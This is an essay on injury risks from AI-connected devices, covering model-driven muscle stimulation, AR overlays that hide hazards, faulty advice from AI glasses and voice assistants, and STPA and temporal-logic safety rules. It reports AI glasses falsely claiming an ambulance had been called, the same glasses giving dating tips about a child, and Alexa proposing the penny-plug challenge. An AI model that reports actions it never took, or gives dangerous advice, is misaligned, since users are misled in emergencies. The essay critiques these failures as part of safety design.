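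Human Operator's *We gave AI a body* sets out five steps: voice, camera, the model's plan, relays and stimulation. The relays are electrically operated switches that direct pulses from a stimulator to different electrodes. The steps include no joint limits and no confirmation of the plan before the current is applied. The electrodes move only the fingers and wrist, so a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone when the user is sitting at a desk and waving, but the same finger movement could cause injury if the hand were around a knife or a car's gear lever.

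A team member's account, also titled *Human Operator*, presents the project as a provocation to start a discussion about agency and control. The project shows that a few people can connect a commercial model to someone's nerves in two days, using parts that do not include the safety checks, though it would be unfair to judge such quick work as a finished product. A relay can also stick closed, like the switch on a haptic heater, so anyone building such a device needs at least a switch that directly cuts the stimulator's output, within reach of the other hand.

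### Waiting for the user's own muscle

Myo Action has no AI model choosing movements. Sensors on the skin use electromyography (EMG) to detect the electrical activity that appears in a muscle tens of milliseconds before the limb moves. The device then stimulates that muscle for 40 milliseconds, which speeds up a movement the user has already begun. This works because an electrically triggered contraction builds up faster than a voluntary one. Software caps the current at 20 mA, and the user can switch the detection off with a touch button.

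In the simple reaction task, the average time fell from 198.6 to 175.3 ms. Tanaka and colleagues used the red and green lights to test whether users kept control. They also compared Myo Action with EMS that fired at a preset time, and asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they felt in control of their action.

| Measure | Myo Action | EMS at a preset time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response to the light | 89.2% | 50.4% |
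| Feeling of control when they should tap | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Feeling of control when they should keep still | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Average reaction time to the green light | 242 ms | 232 ms |

Waiting for the muscle signal added a delay of about 10 ms but gave the person back the choice of whether to move. Some false triggers still moved the finger when the person meant to keep still.

Safety depends mainly on whether the user can stop the movement, not on whether they feel in control. The feeling still matters because a user who mistakes the device's movement for their own has no reason to stop it. In one study, six of the 12 participants were confused about whether they or the device had started the movement when electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) fired at a preset time.

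Myo Action's trigger can detect that a muscle has started to contract, but not whether the movement is a good idea. Reflexively reaching for a falling knife could trigger it as readily as reaching for a pen, and because the movement is faster, the user has less time to reconsider. The method also can't teach someone a movement they don't know how to begin.

Ho's system can teach such movements, but its user gives up much more control. The user decides whether to start, while the model chooses the movement and the system sets its timing. Combining the two methods would return some of that control. The model could suggest a movement through the tactile mode, which the user feels without being moved, and the system could apply full stimulation only when the user's own muscle began to contract. This would be a sensible default for healthy users, who can usually make the movement once they know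 what it is. People whose paralysed muscles produce no signal would need another trigger, such as a switch they must hold down with the other hand.

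## Virtual objects that block the view or take attention

Muscle stimulation moves the wearer directly, whereas an AR display changes what the wearer sees before they move, and that change can lead to injury in four ways. A virtual object can hide a real hazard, or distract the wearer from one in plain view. A headset that shows the room through cameras can distort distances or display the scene with a delay. Virtual content can also lead the wearer into a wall or off a step. No single remedy prevents all four problems. For example, making a virtual panel transparent reveals the car behind it, but the wearer may still not notice the car.

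### Covered hazards and unnoticed ones

In *ARTOO-DARTU*, Fronk, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated a warehouse where a worker in an AR headset walks among robots with status displays floating above them. The displays hid a shelf label the worker needed in about 0.1 percent of video frames with two robots and in 0.4 percent with ten. That is rarer than the paper's word "frequently" suggests, although hiding a hazard even briefly could be dangerous at the wrong moment. The paper also cites US workplace data for 2023 that attribute at least 180 warehouse injuries to a blocked or impaired view. That count includes obstructions of every kind, so it is limited evidence about AR.

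The evidence on attention is stronger, and much of it comes from aviation. A head-up display projects flight data onto the pilot's view ahead. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025), in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS*, describe a NASA experiment in which an aircraft unexpectedly taxied onto the runway. Pilots took longer to respond with a head-up display than with lower instruments, and two of the eight never noticed it. The group was too small for statistical analysis, but a larger simulator study that showed the same symbols in both positions also found slower responses with the head-up display.

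People can look towards something and fail to perceive it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment, over half of the viewers who were counting basketball passes missed a woman in a gorilla costume. Viewers missed unexpected people more often when the experimenters superimposed semi-transparent films of the players. An AR overlay resembles those films, so users may still miss what is behind a message that has been faded to half strength.

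The best injury evidence comes from the phone game Pokémon Go, which places virtual creatures at real locations. In *Death by Pokémon GO*, Faccio and McConnell studied police reports from an Indiana county for the 148 days after the game's release. Crashes rose disproportionately near game locations where people could play while driving, but not near those where they could not. The estimated toll included two additional deaths. Those drivers had to look down at a phone, so the effect may be larger or smaller with glasses.

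### Distorted distances and misdirected steps

Headsets that show the room through cameras can misrepresent its depth and scale, according to *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (Chinichian and Palm, 2026), a review by two employees of an AR company. Biocca and Rolland measured one such effect in 1998 with a prototype whose cameras sat 165 mm in front of the wearer's eyes and 62 mm above them. Wearers worked 43 percent more slowly on a pegboard task and pointed less accurately, and their pointing was still inaccurate just after they removed the headset. The effect is probably smaller in modern headsets, which have cameras closer to the eyes and correct the picture. The after-effect is still a reason to wait a little after taking off a headset before driving or using a sharp tool.

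Delay adds a separate error. If the camera picture arrives 40 ms late, a car travelling at 50 km/h is already 0.56 m beyond where the wearer sees it. With a delay of half a second, the error is about 7 m. The headset therefore has to show each frame without waiting for an AI model that takes half a second to examine it.

Virtual objects can also change where people walk. According to a study abstract listed by CPS-VO, people wearing HoloLens, Microsoft's AR headset, stepped around virtual objects for fear of tripping. Someone who sidesteps a virtual dog on a narrow pavement could step into traffic. AI companions may add to the risk if people follow them. *If I Can See You* (Chen, Zhan and Jin, 2026) asked 17 users of AI companions to imagine them in mixed-reality glasses, and lists "misguided spatial action" among the risks. This risk is speculative because it concerns a future product and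 isn't based on any injuries.

Cucher and colleagues estimated from US emergency-department records that about 1,300 people needed treatment for injuries related to VR headsets in 2021 (*Virtual reality consumer product injuries*, 2023). Fractures were the most common diagnosis, at about 30 percent. The figures don't include a rate per hour of use, and they can't be used to distinguish people whom the game led into a wall from people who forgot where the wall was.

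### Checking each request to draw

Microsoft's early guidelines for HoloLens advised developers not to cover too much of the user's view, but the headset did not enforce this. *Securing Augmented Reality Output* (Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype called Arya that enforces such rules. Arya checks each application's request to draw a virtual object against a set of output policies. A policy combines a condition, such as "this object covers a person", with an action. Arya can fade, slow or remove an object, or refuse to create it. *Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality*, the group's later retrospective, lists three dangers that such checks address: content that hides another application's content, content that hides something real, and content that startles the user.

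Consider a message panel that appears while someone waits at a pedestrian crossing. A suitable policy would be: "Near a crossing, if a virtual object covers a vehicle, a person or a traffic signal, set its maximum opacity to zero." Arya would apply it as follows:

1. The messaging application asks to draw the panel. Recognisers, programs that find objects in the camera picture, detect nothing important behind it, so the panel appears.
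2. A car drives behind the panel. The application has made no new request, so a check at creation alone would miss the car. Arya checks again on every frame, finds the overlap and makes the panel invisible.
3. The application asks for full opacity. The limit of zero still applies, so the panel doesn't flash back even for one frame.
4. Arya notifies the application that the limit has changed but withholds the reason, because the reason could reveal private details of the surroundings.
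5. The car passes, the limit rises and the application may show the panel again.

Policies that move virtual objects can conflict. One policy might move a panel off a car and onto a traffic signal, and a second might move it off the signal and back over the car, so that the panel keeps jumping between the two. Lebeck and colleagues avoided this in their system, Arya, by only letting policies make content less intrusive. If one policy limits opacity to 50 percent and another to 30 percent, then 30 percent satisfies both. As a result, Arya cannot move a useful collision warning aside when it covers a road sign.

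Lebeck and colleagues call the design fail-safe because a faulty policy can only remove content. The design is fail-safe only if the view without virtual content is the safe state. A faulty policy could remove a collision warning, or an overlay that someone with poor sight needs to find the kerb. They suggest that a later system could give safety-critical applications priority.

Checking the policies takes little computing time in ordinary use. With 48 virtual objects, seven policies made almost no difference to the frame rate. With 500 objects, the most demanding policy cut it from 51 to 32 frames per second. But the tests took place in a simulated world that gave Arya every person's exact position, and a real recogniser's output will sometimes be uncertain. Hiding a message for a second does very little harm, so by the earlier threshold calculation the panel should disappear even when there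 is only a slight chance that a car is behind it.

### Deciding what must stay visible

A program can measure overlap by counting pixels. If *K* is the set of pixels that a real object occupies and *V* is the set that virtual content occupies, the content blocks the object when

|*K* ∩ *V*| ≥ *α*|*K*|,

where the vertical bars mean the number of pixels and *α* is a chosen threshold. Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova (2025), in *ViDDAR*, set *α* to 0.25. If a stop sign occupies 2,000 pixels and a virtual arrow covers 600 of them, the overlap is 30 percent and the arrow blocks the sign.

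The formula cannot determine which objects matter. A stop sign at a junction matters to a driver, but one for sale in a shop doesn't, even if the overlap is identical. The result also depends on which object is measured. Suppose a panel hides a 600-pixel pedestrian on a crossing that fills 40,000 pixels. The panel covers 100 percent of the pedestrian but only 1.5 percent of the crossing, so a system that protects "the crossing" would leave the panel in place.

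ViDDAR makes this choice with a vision-language model (VLM), which names the object that most needs attention in the plain camera picture. A second model finds that object and a third outlines it. The program then compares the outline with the pixels that the virtual content has changed, and makes the content more transparent if it covers too much of the object.

Xiu and colleagues tested this on 306 pairs of pictures, with and without virtual shapes. Each pair had one important object.

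| Method | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Researchers supply the important object | 93.1% |
| ViDDAR with GPT-4o naming the object | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o names the object and judges the overlap itself | 81.0% |
| Program assumes that areas with many edges matter | 52.0% |
| Program assumes that visually striking areas matter | 51.6% |

The last two methods did little better than chance. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was good at choosing the object but worse at judging how much of it was covered, so it makes sense to split the two tasks. The 92.2 percent figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 25 percent threshold after examining the same pictures.

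ViDDAR's reported delay of 533 ms excludes its slowest step, in which a vision-language model (VLM) names the object to protect. The user had to start that step by hand, and it typically took more than six seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel more than 80 m. A VLM is therefore better suited to adding unusual objects, such as a warning sign in a laboratory, to the list of things to protect. Vehicles, people and stairs should be on the list from the start, with a fast detector looking for them.

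*Real-Time Visual Obstruction Detection in Surgical Augmented Reality* (Yang, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system for surgery that reduces the delay by running the models on a nearby computer. A small VLM lists the surgical tools in view, and another model outlines each one. If the number of outlines matches the number of names, the system accepts the list. Otherwise it queries a larger VLM. The system judged 87.4 percent of 350 pictures correctly and took 479 ms on average, including the naming step. However, it looks only for the tools that the small VLM has listed, so the numbers can still match if that VLM misses one of two scalpels. Each test picture contained a single tool, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen on a crowded tray.

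Virtual content can be dangerous even when it covers nothing important. *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience* (Xiu, 2025) gives the example of a virtual arrow that directs people away from a hospital's emergency room. Xiu's VIM-Sense system looks for such content by comparing the text and meaning of the user's view with and without the virtual content. It was correct on about 88.9 percent of 452 pairs of short clips, with an average delay of 7.17 seconds. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later tested 11 vision-language models on 312 videos and found that it was still difficult to combine accuracy with speed. A delay of several seconds is acceptable for an arrow that stays on a hospital wall for months, because the system can check it before anyone follows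 it.

### A warehouse game with and without fading

Fronk and colleagues tested whether uncovering real objects helps people work. Participants wore a HoloLens 2 and directed a small wheeled robot. Virtual displays around the robot showed its position, condition and planned path. Software searched the camera image for text and objects. If a display overlapped more than 30 percent of one of these items, the display became fully transparent until it had moved at least 20 cm. The whole process took 346 ms on average.

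The 34 participants played a game based on warehouse picking, in an area 2.4 m square. In each round they sent the robot to 15 targets as fast as they could. Ten were visible virtual monsters, and the other five were "inside" real boxes, which participants had to identify from a printed label or an object on top. Half the participants had the fading software in every round, and the other half never had it. Everyone played three rounds in random order: one without the robot displays, one with them, and one with the displays plus arrows above the correct boxes.

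| Round | Average time per target, with fading | Average time per target, without fading |
|---|---|---|
| No robot displays | 38.2 s | 35.5 s |
| Robot displays | 31.8 s | 44.8 s |
| Robot displays and arrows | 36.0 s | 41.8 s |

The displays made people about 17 percent faster with fading and about 26 percent slower without it. The gap was widest for the real boxes. In the round with displays but no arrows, these took 32.7 seconds with fading and 57.9 without it. In the round with arrows, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

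The experiment is good evidence that covering real objects interferes with a task that depends on seeing them, but it measured speed, not injuries, and none of the participants were warehouse workers. It also shows a weakness of fading. The software keeps every label it finds visible, even if that means hiding the robot's planned path, which a worker might need to see to keep out of the robot's way.

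The arrows caused a different problem when some participants sent the robot to the spot under an arrow. That spot was inside a box, and the robot bumped into the box. Yet 65 percent of participants liked the round with arrows best, so popularity is a poor guide to which overlays should be on by default.

### When the wearer walks or drives

Headset makers have focused on keeping people inside a safe area. Apple's developer documentation for the Vision Pro describes a boundary 1.5 m from where the wearer's head is when a fully immersive scene starts. If the wearer's head crosses it, the headset stops the scene and shows the room. Meta's Quest headsets show a grid when the wearer nears the edge of the play area and switch to the camera view when the wearer leaves it. Both companies warn against wearing their headsets while driving.

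A boundary protects people only if the space inside it stays clear and they stay within it. *Chameleon* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites observations of players who deliberately crossed the boundary because they thought they knew the room. Fixed boundaries also don't suit glasses that people wear around town, and a display that went blank at every step would be useless for walking directions. Glasses need to respond to what the wearer is doing. Motion sensors can detect walking or travel in a car, but they can't easily distinguish a driver from a passenger. The default should be to treat the wearer as the driver, since changing the setting is only a small inconvenience for a passenger.

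For drivers, NHTSA has published a limit that designers of AR displays could adapt. Its voluntary 2013 guidelines cover tasks on screens built into cars. At least 21 of 24 test drivers must be able to complete the task with:

- an average glance away from the road of no more than 2 seconds;
- no more than 15 percent of glances longer than 2 seconds;
- no more than 12 seconds of looking away in total.

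In 2 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m and a pedestrian at 1.4 m/s walks 2.8 m, far enough to step off a kerb into a lane of traffic. A similar limit for glasses would favour messages readable in a single short glance and rule out long texts while the wearer is moving.

However, the guidelines measure where the eyes point. Someone reading a message that floats above the road may be looking straight at the car in front without noticing its brake lights. An AR display could therefore pass a glance test and still be dangerous. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard propose measuring missed events instead. In their study, people drove a real car on a real road while reading AR messages and trying to detect stimuli ahead. According to Chinichian and Palm, industrial AR has no widely adopted standard for tests of this kind, although factories contain moving machinery. A workable limit for glasses would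 set both a maximum reading time and a maximum share of missed hazards compared with wearing no display.

### Less content or hazard cues

Overlays can also prevent accidents, so blanking the display removes that benefit. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which boxes drawn around pedestrians or braking cars made drivers less likely to miss them. Yu and colleagues cite another in which a high-contrast overlay that showed depth reduced collisions among people with retinitis pigmentosa, a disease that narrows the field of vision.

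In Yu and colleagues' VR experiment, 42 participants spent ten minutes reaching for floating bubbles among real furniture, which the headset showed in one of three ways. One group saw the furniture as it was, with a red light on dangerous objects. Another saw the same woodland texture on everything. The third saw textures that matched the danger, such as moss on soft objects and flames or thorns on hazardous ones. The average number of contacts with dangerous objects was 2.07 with red lights, 4.29 with the uniform texture and 0.07 with the danger-matched textures. A "contact" meant a fingertip within 5 cm for at least 0.2 seconds, so the count includes near misses. Yu and colleagues report a clear reduction in contacts only in comparison with the uniform texture. The result supports marking hazards over disguising them, but no group had a plain view of the room.

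Cues can make unmarked hazards harder to notice. Chinichian and Palm report that people using AR systematically miss safety-critical things that the display doesn't highlight, especially when the overlay is central and the task is demanding. Whether cues help overall therefore depends on how many hazards the system finds. Let *d* be the share of hazards that it marks, *m*<sub>0</sub> the share that people miss without cues, *m*<sub>c</sub> the share of marked hazards they miss, and *m*<sub>u</sub> the share of unmarked hazards they miss when cues are on. Cues reduce the total number of misses when

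*d* > (*m*<sub>u</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>)/(*m*<sub>u</sub> − *m*<sub>c</sub>).

Suppose, with invented figures, that people miss 10 percent of hazards without cues. With cues on, they miss 4 percent of marked hazards and 20 percent of unmarked ones. The system then has to mark more than 62.5 percent of hazards to reduce the total number missed. A detector might reach that rate in daylight but not at night, so the glasses should turn off the cues in poor conditions and alert the wearer that the cues are off.

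The cue also has to appear in the right place. Chinichian and Palm cite a test of commercial tracking systems in a large factory, where the scale was off by about 14 cm for every metre walked. After 10 m, a box fixed to a position on the system's map could be 1.4 m from the hazard and might cover another one. Drawing the box from the current camera image avoids this drift, but not the delay. An empty outline does less harm if it is misplaced.

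By default, the display should show most people less content while they are moving, and it should outline the hazards that the system detects reliably. Someone walking on a clear path could have one short item at the edge of the display. On stairs, at kerbs and while driving, the display should show only hazard outlines. People who rely on an overlay to see obstacles need it to stay on, with a sound to warn them if it fails.

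## Wrong advice from glasses and voice assistants

AI glasses and voice assistants can also cause injury by giving false advice. The danger depends largely on whether the user can check the advice before acting on it. Someone reading it on a laptop can open the source or compare it with another page. Checking is much harder while giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which takes both hands and almost two chest compressions a second. The user hears the answer once, usually without a source, and picking up a phone to search would interrupt the compressions.

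Some false answers also take away the reason to check them. A bystander with first-aid training may notice if an assistant gives the wrong rhythm for chest compressions. But if the assistant falsely reports that an ambulance is coming, the bystander has no reason to call one, and a ten-minute wait would seem normal.

Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues (1993), in *Predicting Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, give a rough idea of what such a delay costs. They fitted a formula to cardiac arrests in King County, Washington. If *c*, *d* and *a* are the minutes from collapse to CPR, to an electric shock from a defibrillator and to advanced care by paramedics, the chance of survival in percent is about

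67 − 2.3*c* − 1.1*d* − 2.1*a*.

With CPR after 1 minute, a shock after 8 and advanced care after 10, the estimated chance of survival is 35 percent. If a false report delays the emergency call by five minutes, the bystander still starts CPR after 1 minute, but the shock and the paramedics come five minutes later and the estimate drops to 19 percent. The data are more than 30 years old and cover only patients whose heart rhythm a shock can correct, so the exact numbers won't apply to a Dutch street in 2026.

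### The Dutch tests of six pairs of glasses

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch privacy and AI supervisor, found this error when it examined six pairs of AI camera glasses in September and October 2026. It published the results on 19 November. According to Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026), it tested two of the pairs at length in simulated situations where people's safety was at stake. In one situation, a user asked for advice on resuscitating someone, and the glasses replied several times that an ambulance was already on its way, though nobody had contacted the emergency services. According to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026), the authority warned that a user could conclude there was no need to call 112, the European emergency number.

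The glasses also made mistakes with medicine leaflets and extreme weather warnings. In another test, they disregarded safety warnings on toys for young children. One pair gave dating tips to a tester who showed it an AI-generated picture of a young girl and asked for help getting a date. When the tester pointed out the large age difference, the glasses suggested asking her age.

The authority did not name the brands because it had tested only a sample. Prices ranged from under €100 to over €500, but the authority would not link any result to a price, according to KBY Technologies' *AI Camera Glasses*, which relies on reporting by The Register. Buyers therefore can't tell whether the false ambulance report came from a cheap pair or a leading one. Users also don't learn which AI models process their data, according to *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026),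 so the errors may come from a model well behind the best of late 2026.

The authority's announcement doesn't give the number of trials either, and several false reports in one conversation are not independent. Still, the error is unlikely to be extremely rare. If it occurred in one emergency in 1,000, a tester who staged 20 emergencies would have a 2 percent chance of seeing it.

### Earlier voice assistants

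The best-known case of dangerous advice from a voice assistant occurred in December 2021, when a ten-year-old girl in the United States asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge. Alexa suggested pushing a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touching a coin to the exposed prongs, which can cause a shock, burns or a fire. Her mother was in the room and stepped in, according to *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* (BBC News, 2021). Amazon said it had fixed the error.

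Alexa had taken the words from a web page that warned parents about the challenge. The sentence it read out accurately described the challenge, but Alexa left out the warning around it.

In tests from the same period, assistants often could not answer medical questions at all. In *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health, Interpersonal Violence, and Physical Health*, Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016) tested phone assistants with statements about health. Samsung's S Voice answered "My head hurts" with "It's on your shoulders." Murk, Goralnick and colleagues (2023), in *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*, asked each of four assistants eight questions about CPR. Only nine of the 32 answers suggested calling the emergency services, and four gave spoken instructions.

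Useless answers like these can waste time, but they are less dangerous than wrong answers a user might act on, because they make it obvious that the user needs help from somewhere else. *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 54 people tried to solve medical problems with Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant and said what they would do as a result. The participants reached an answer in 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of those 168, what they planned to do could have harmed a patient, and in 27 it could have caused a death.

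Those 49 cases are 29 percent of the answers but only 12 percent of the tasks, because the assistants so often failed to answer. An assistant that always answered would do more harm than these did unless at most 12 percent of its answers were harmful. Current language models have far more medical knowledge and probably meet that threshold easily on common questions. They can also process a whole web page, including the warning that Alexa left out. But they can write a fluent sentence that isn't based on any source, as the glasses did about the ambulance.

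### Reporting an action that never happened

A device's false report about its own action is in one respect easier to prevent than a false medical claim. The device can always check whether it has placed a call, while no assistant can look up with certainty whether a stranger's chest pain is a heart attack.

The glasses probably made this mistake because people in emergency calls and first-aid stories very often reassure the caller that an ambulance is on its way. A language model can produce that sentence even if the glasses can't make a phone call, unless something checks the text against the record of what the device did.

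By default, an assistant should report an action as done only after the device that carried it out has confirmed it. A fixed program can choose the wording based on the state of the call, and the model should not influence it.

| State of the call | What the assistant may say |
|---|---|
| No call placed | "I have not called anyone. Call 112 now." |
| Phone dialling | "Calling 112." |
| Operator on the line | "You are connected to 112. Say where you are." |
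| Call dropped, or no status available | "I can't tell whether the call went through. Call 112 yourself or shout for help." |

No row lets the assistant announce that an ambulance has left, because a phone can't detect that. The operator can tell the user directly.

This default can do harm when an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. Suppose 3 percent of commands never reach the device, and 3 percent of confirmations never reach the assistant. The assistant then gets no confirmation about 5.9 percent of the time, and in almost half of those cases the device has done what the user asked. If the action was a 112 call, the user phones twice, which does little harm. With an automatic medicine dispenser, an assistant that reports "that didn't work" may lead someone to take a second dose. The assistant needs a separate message for "unknown", along with a safe next step, such as counting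 the tablets before trying again.

A confirmation is also only as reliable as the signal behind it. The recording light on camera glasses is meant to show when the device is recording. Manufacturers say that covering the light should prevent recording, but five of the six pairs in the Dutch tests kept recording with the light covered. For a heater or a lock, the confirmation should come from a fresh measurement of temperature or bolt position, because an acknowledgement of the command shows only that the message arrived.

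### Reading labels and warnings

When an assistant reads out a medicine leaflet, an omission can be as dangerous as an error. A common paracetamol label allows an adult two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. If the assistant accurately reads out only the first half, someone who takes two tablets every four hours gets 6 g a day, when the limit is 4 g.

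An assistant should read a safety label in full and word for word, or decline to read it, because a listener can't tell what a summary left out. It must also check that it has the full text, since a thumb can hide the daily maximum and glare can hide a decimal point, turning 2.5 mg into 25 mg. Prescription packs in the European Union carry a two-dimensional barcode that identifies the product. An assistant could use it to fetch the official leaflet and compare that with the camera image.

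Following the rule to the letter would hurt people who need help quickly. A 1,500-word leaflet takes ten minutes to read aloud at normal speed, and someone with a severe allergic reaction needs the three lines on how to use the adrenaline pen. The assistant should read those lines word for word and mention that the leaflet says more. For doses, it should always read the amount, the interval and the daily maximum together.

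Declining to answer can also do harm, mostly to the people with the most to gain from the glasses. The Dutch authority considers the glasses potentially valuable for people who have poor sight or difficulty reading. It advised against buying them for general use but allowed for these uses, while Bits of Freedom's *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026) calls for taking them off the market altogether. If the assistant responds to a label with "I can't read this reliably", a sighted user can hold the box closer to their eyes, but a blind user may end up guessing which box it is. An assistant that declines should therefore offer another route, such as a call to a pharmacist or a video link to a sighted person.

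Weather warnings need the same care with wording, and they expire. An assistant should read out the official warning, including the area it covers and when it was issued. If it can't get the latest version, it shouldn't say that the storm has passed.

### Dangers the user did not ask about

An assistant can answer a question correctly and still fail to mention a danger in front of the camera. A parent might ask how to assemble a toy when the box has a warning that the small parts can choke a child under three. A cleaner might ask how to remove a stain while holding bleach and an acidic descaler, which release chlorine gas when mixed. The dating advice is another example, since the glasses gave tips even though the picture showed a child.

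The default in these cases is to point out any serious danger before answering, and to refuse if the answer would help someone harm another person. This only works when the model notices the danger, and models still overlook many hazards, as SmartBench found with household sensors. Users therefore can't assume they are safe because the model gave no warning. If a blind user asks whether the way is clear, it is better to answer "I don't see anything in the way, but I can miss steps and glass" than "yes".

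A warning can cause an injury, because a sudden voice in the ear may startle someone on a ladder. As with permission prompts, the assistant should interrupt only for serious harm, and in this case only if the harm could happen within moments. It can put less urgent warnings in the first sentence of its next answer.

### Emergency services first

When someone may be dying, the assistant's first sentence should direct the user to emergency services, whatever the question was. An operator can send help, coach the caller through CPR and correct a mistake by the assistant. This default limits the damage from all the errors above, as long as the assistant doesn't say the call has already been made.

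Telling a user to phone for help "first" delays urgent first aid if they are alone and have to find a phone. A choking adult needs firm blows to the back straight away, and a deep cut needs immediate pressure. Glasses with a phone connection can place the call on a spoken request while the user continues first aid. If the glasses can't make calls, the assistant should tell the user to shout for someone else to phone.

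The default also fails if the assistant applies it too widely. Suppose, with invented figures, that missing a heart attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless call. By the threshold formula, the assistant should send the user to 112 whenever the chance of a heart attack exceeds 0.1 percent, which would include many people with heartburn. If these calls kept operators from other patients, a needless call might be 20 times as harmful, and the threshold would rise to about 2 percent. Below the threshold, the assistant can suggest a doctor's out-of-hours line and list the symptoms that would signal an emergency.

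Speaking at all can be dangerous for someone hiding from a violent partner. An assistant that answers their whispered question by announcing "Call 112" through a loudspeaker reveals where they are hiding and that they plan to get help. It should reply as quietly as the user spoke, or on a screen if there is one.

Advice can also stop halfway. All the AI features that the Dutch authority tested depend on external servers, so a user in a cellar may lose the assistant during CPR. A phone there can sometimes still reach 112 through another company's mobile network, even without an internet connection. The device should store the instruction to call 112 and the basic first aid steps locally, in a fixed text that medical staff have checked.

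## Writing safety constraints that a machine can check

A program cannot follow "switch off when unsure" until someone specifies which device must switch off, what counts as unsure and how many seconds the device has to do so. Designers first have to work out which rules the device needs. They can then write those rules in mathematical logic, in a small programming language, or in plain English for an AI model to interpret.

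### From a possible fire to a rule

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to derive rules from the harm they want to prevent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method in four steps, illustrated here with a portable heater on a smart plug. The safest default is never to start the heater remotely, but suppose someone who can't reach the switch from bed has allowed the assistant to do it.

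The losses to avoid are injuries from fire and from cold. One hazard is a heater running against bedding or with nobody there to notice a fire. Another is a room too cold for the person in it. A broken thermostat is only one possible cause of these hazards, so it doesn't belong on the list. An analysis that listed only broken parts would miss the case where an assistant works as designed but heats an empty room.

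**Control structure.** The engineer draws a diagram showing who can command what and what information comes back. The resident instructs the assistant, the assistant commands the plug, and the plug powers the heater. A motion sensor and the plug's power reading provide the feedback. The diagram shows a gap, because neither of these detects bedding against the heater.

**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and reversing each unsafe action gives a constraint. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) uses a template in which a controller shall, or shall not, provide a certain command in a certain condition.

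| How a command can be unsafe | Unsafe action | Constraint on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No heat while a frail person is in a room below 18 °C | Provide heat in that situation |
| Given when it does harm | Heat while bedding touches the heater | Never heat while bedding touches it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Heat before anyone has checked the space around the heater | Start only after a check |
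| Stopped too soon or kept on too long | Heat for more than 600 seconds after the last person leaves | Switch off within 600 seconds |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the engineer looks for reasons the assistant might break a constraint, such as a motion sensor that misses a sleeping person.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. Their claim applies to the ways a command can go wrong, but not to the situations in which it does, so an engineer who doesn't think of bedding will still leave it out. The method also doesn't supply the numbers, and the handbook's examples for aircraft brakes leave time limits as "TBD seconds". The 600-second limit here allows for a trip to the bathroom, but bedding may catch fire sooner, so the rule about bedding is still needed.

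### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic adds time to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". **G** *φ* means that *φ* is always true, and **F**<sub>[0,*t*]</sub> *φ* means that *φ* is eventually true, at some moment within the next *t* seconds. The last constraint in the table becomes

**G**((heater on ∧ room empty) → **F**<sub>[0,600]</sub> heater off),

where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "if … then". In words, whenever the heater is on and the room is empty, the heater goes off within 600 seconds.

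The formula has two faults. If someone leaves at 10:00 and returns at 10:05, the heater still has to go off by 10:10, even though the person is back. And a heater that goes off for one second every ten minutes satisfies the rule while heating an empty room all day. Replacing "heater off" with "heater off or room occupied" corrects the first fault. Correcting the second requires another rule, that the assistant never sends an "on" command while the room is empty. The English sentence had the same faults, but they are easier to find in the formula because each term has an exact meaning.

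Rules about order can use "until", but *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) defines "*φ*<sub>1</sub> until *φ*<sub>2</sub>" to require that *φ*<sub>2</sub> happen within a set time. A heater that nobody ever checks would therefore break the rule "the heater stays off until someone checks it", even if it stayed off. A better rule is that whenever the heater is on, someone has already checked it.

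In a dissertation on software safety, Abdulkhaleq developed an algorithm that translates STPA results into temporal logic. A program can then search for sequences of events that break the rules. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of search on a simulated calendar assistant that might reveal a medical appointment while rescheduling a meeting. The search quickly found leaks when the assistant had no rules, but found none once rules were added, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings. The search covered every sequence up to a certain length, but in a simplified model of the assistant, so it tested the rules and not a working product.

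### How close a device came to breaking a rule

A true-or-false answer does not distinguish a robot arm that stayed far below its speed limit from one that nearly exceeded it. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed and temperature, adds a robustness score, the margin by which the system kept or broke the rule. The score is positive if the system kept the rule and negative if it broke it. According to *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017), a score of exactly zero does not determine whether the system kept the rule.

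For the robot arm that had to stay below 0.49 m/s to protect a standing person's lower leg, the margin at any moment is 0.49 m/s minus the arm's speed. Here are five readings, taken 0.1 seconds apart.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Margin (m/s) | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

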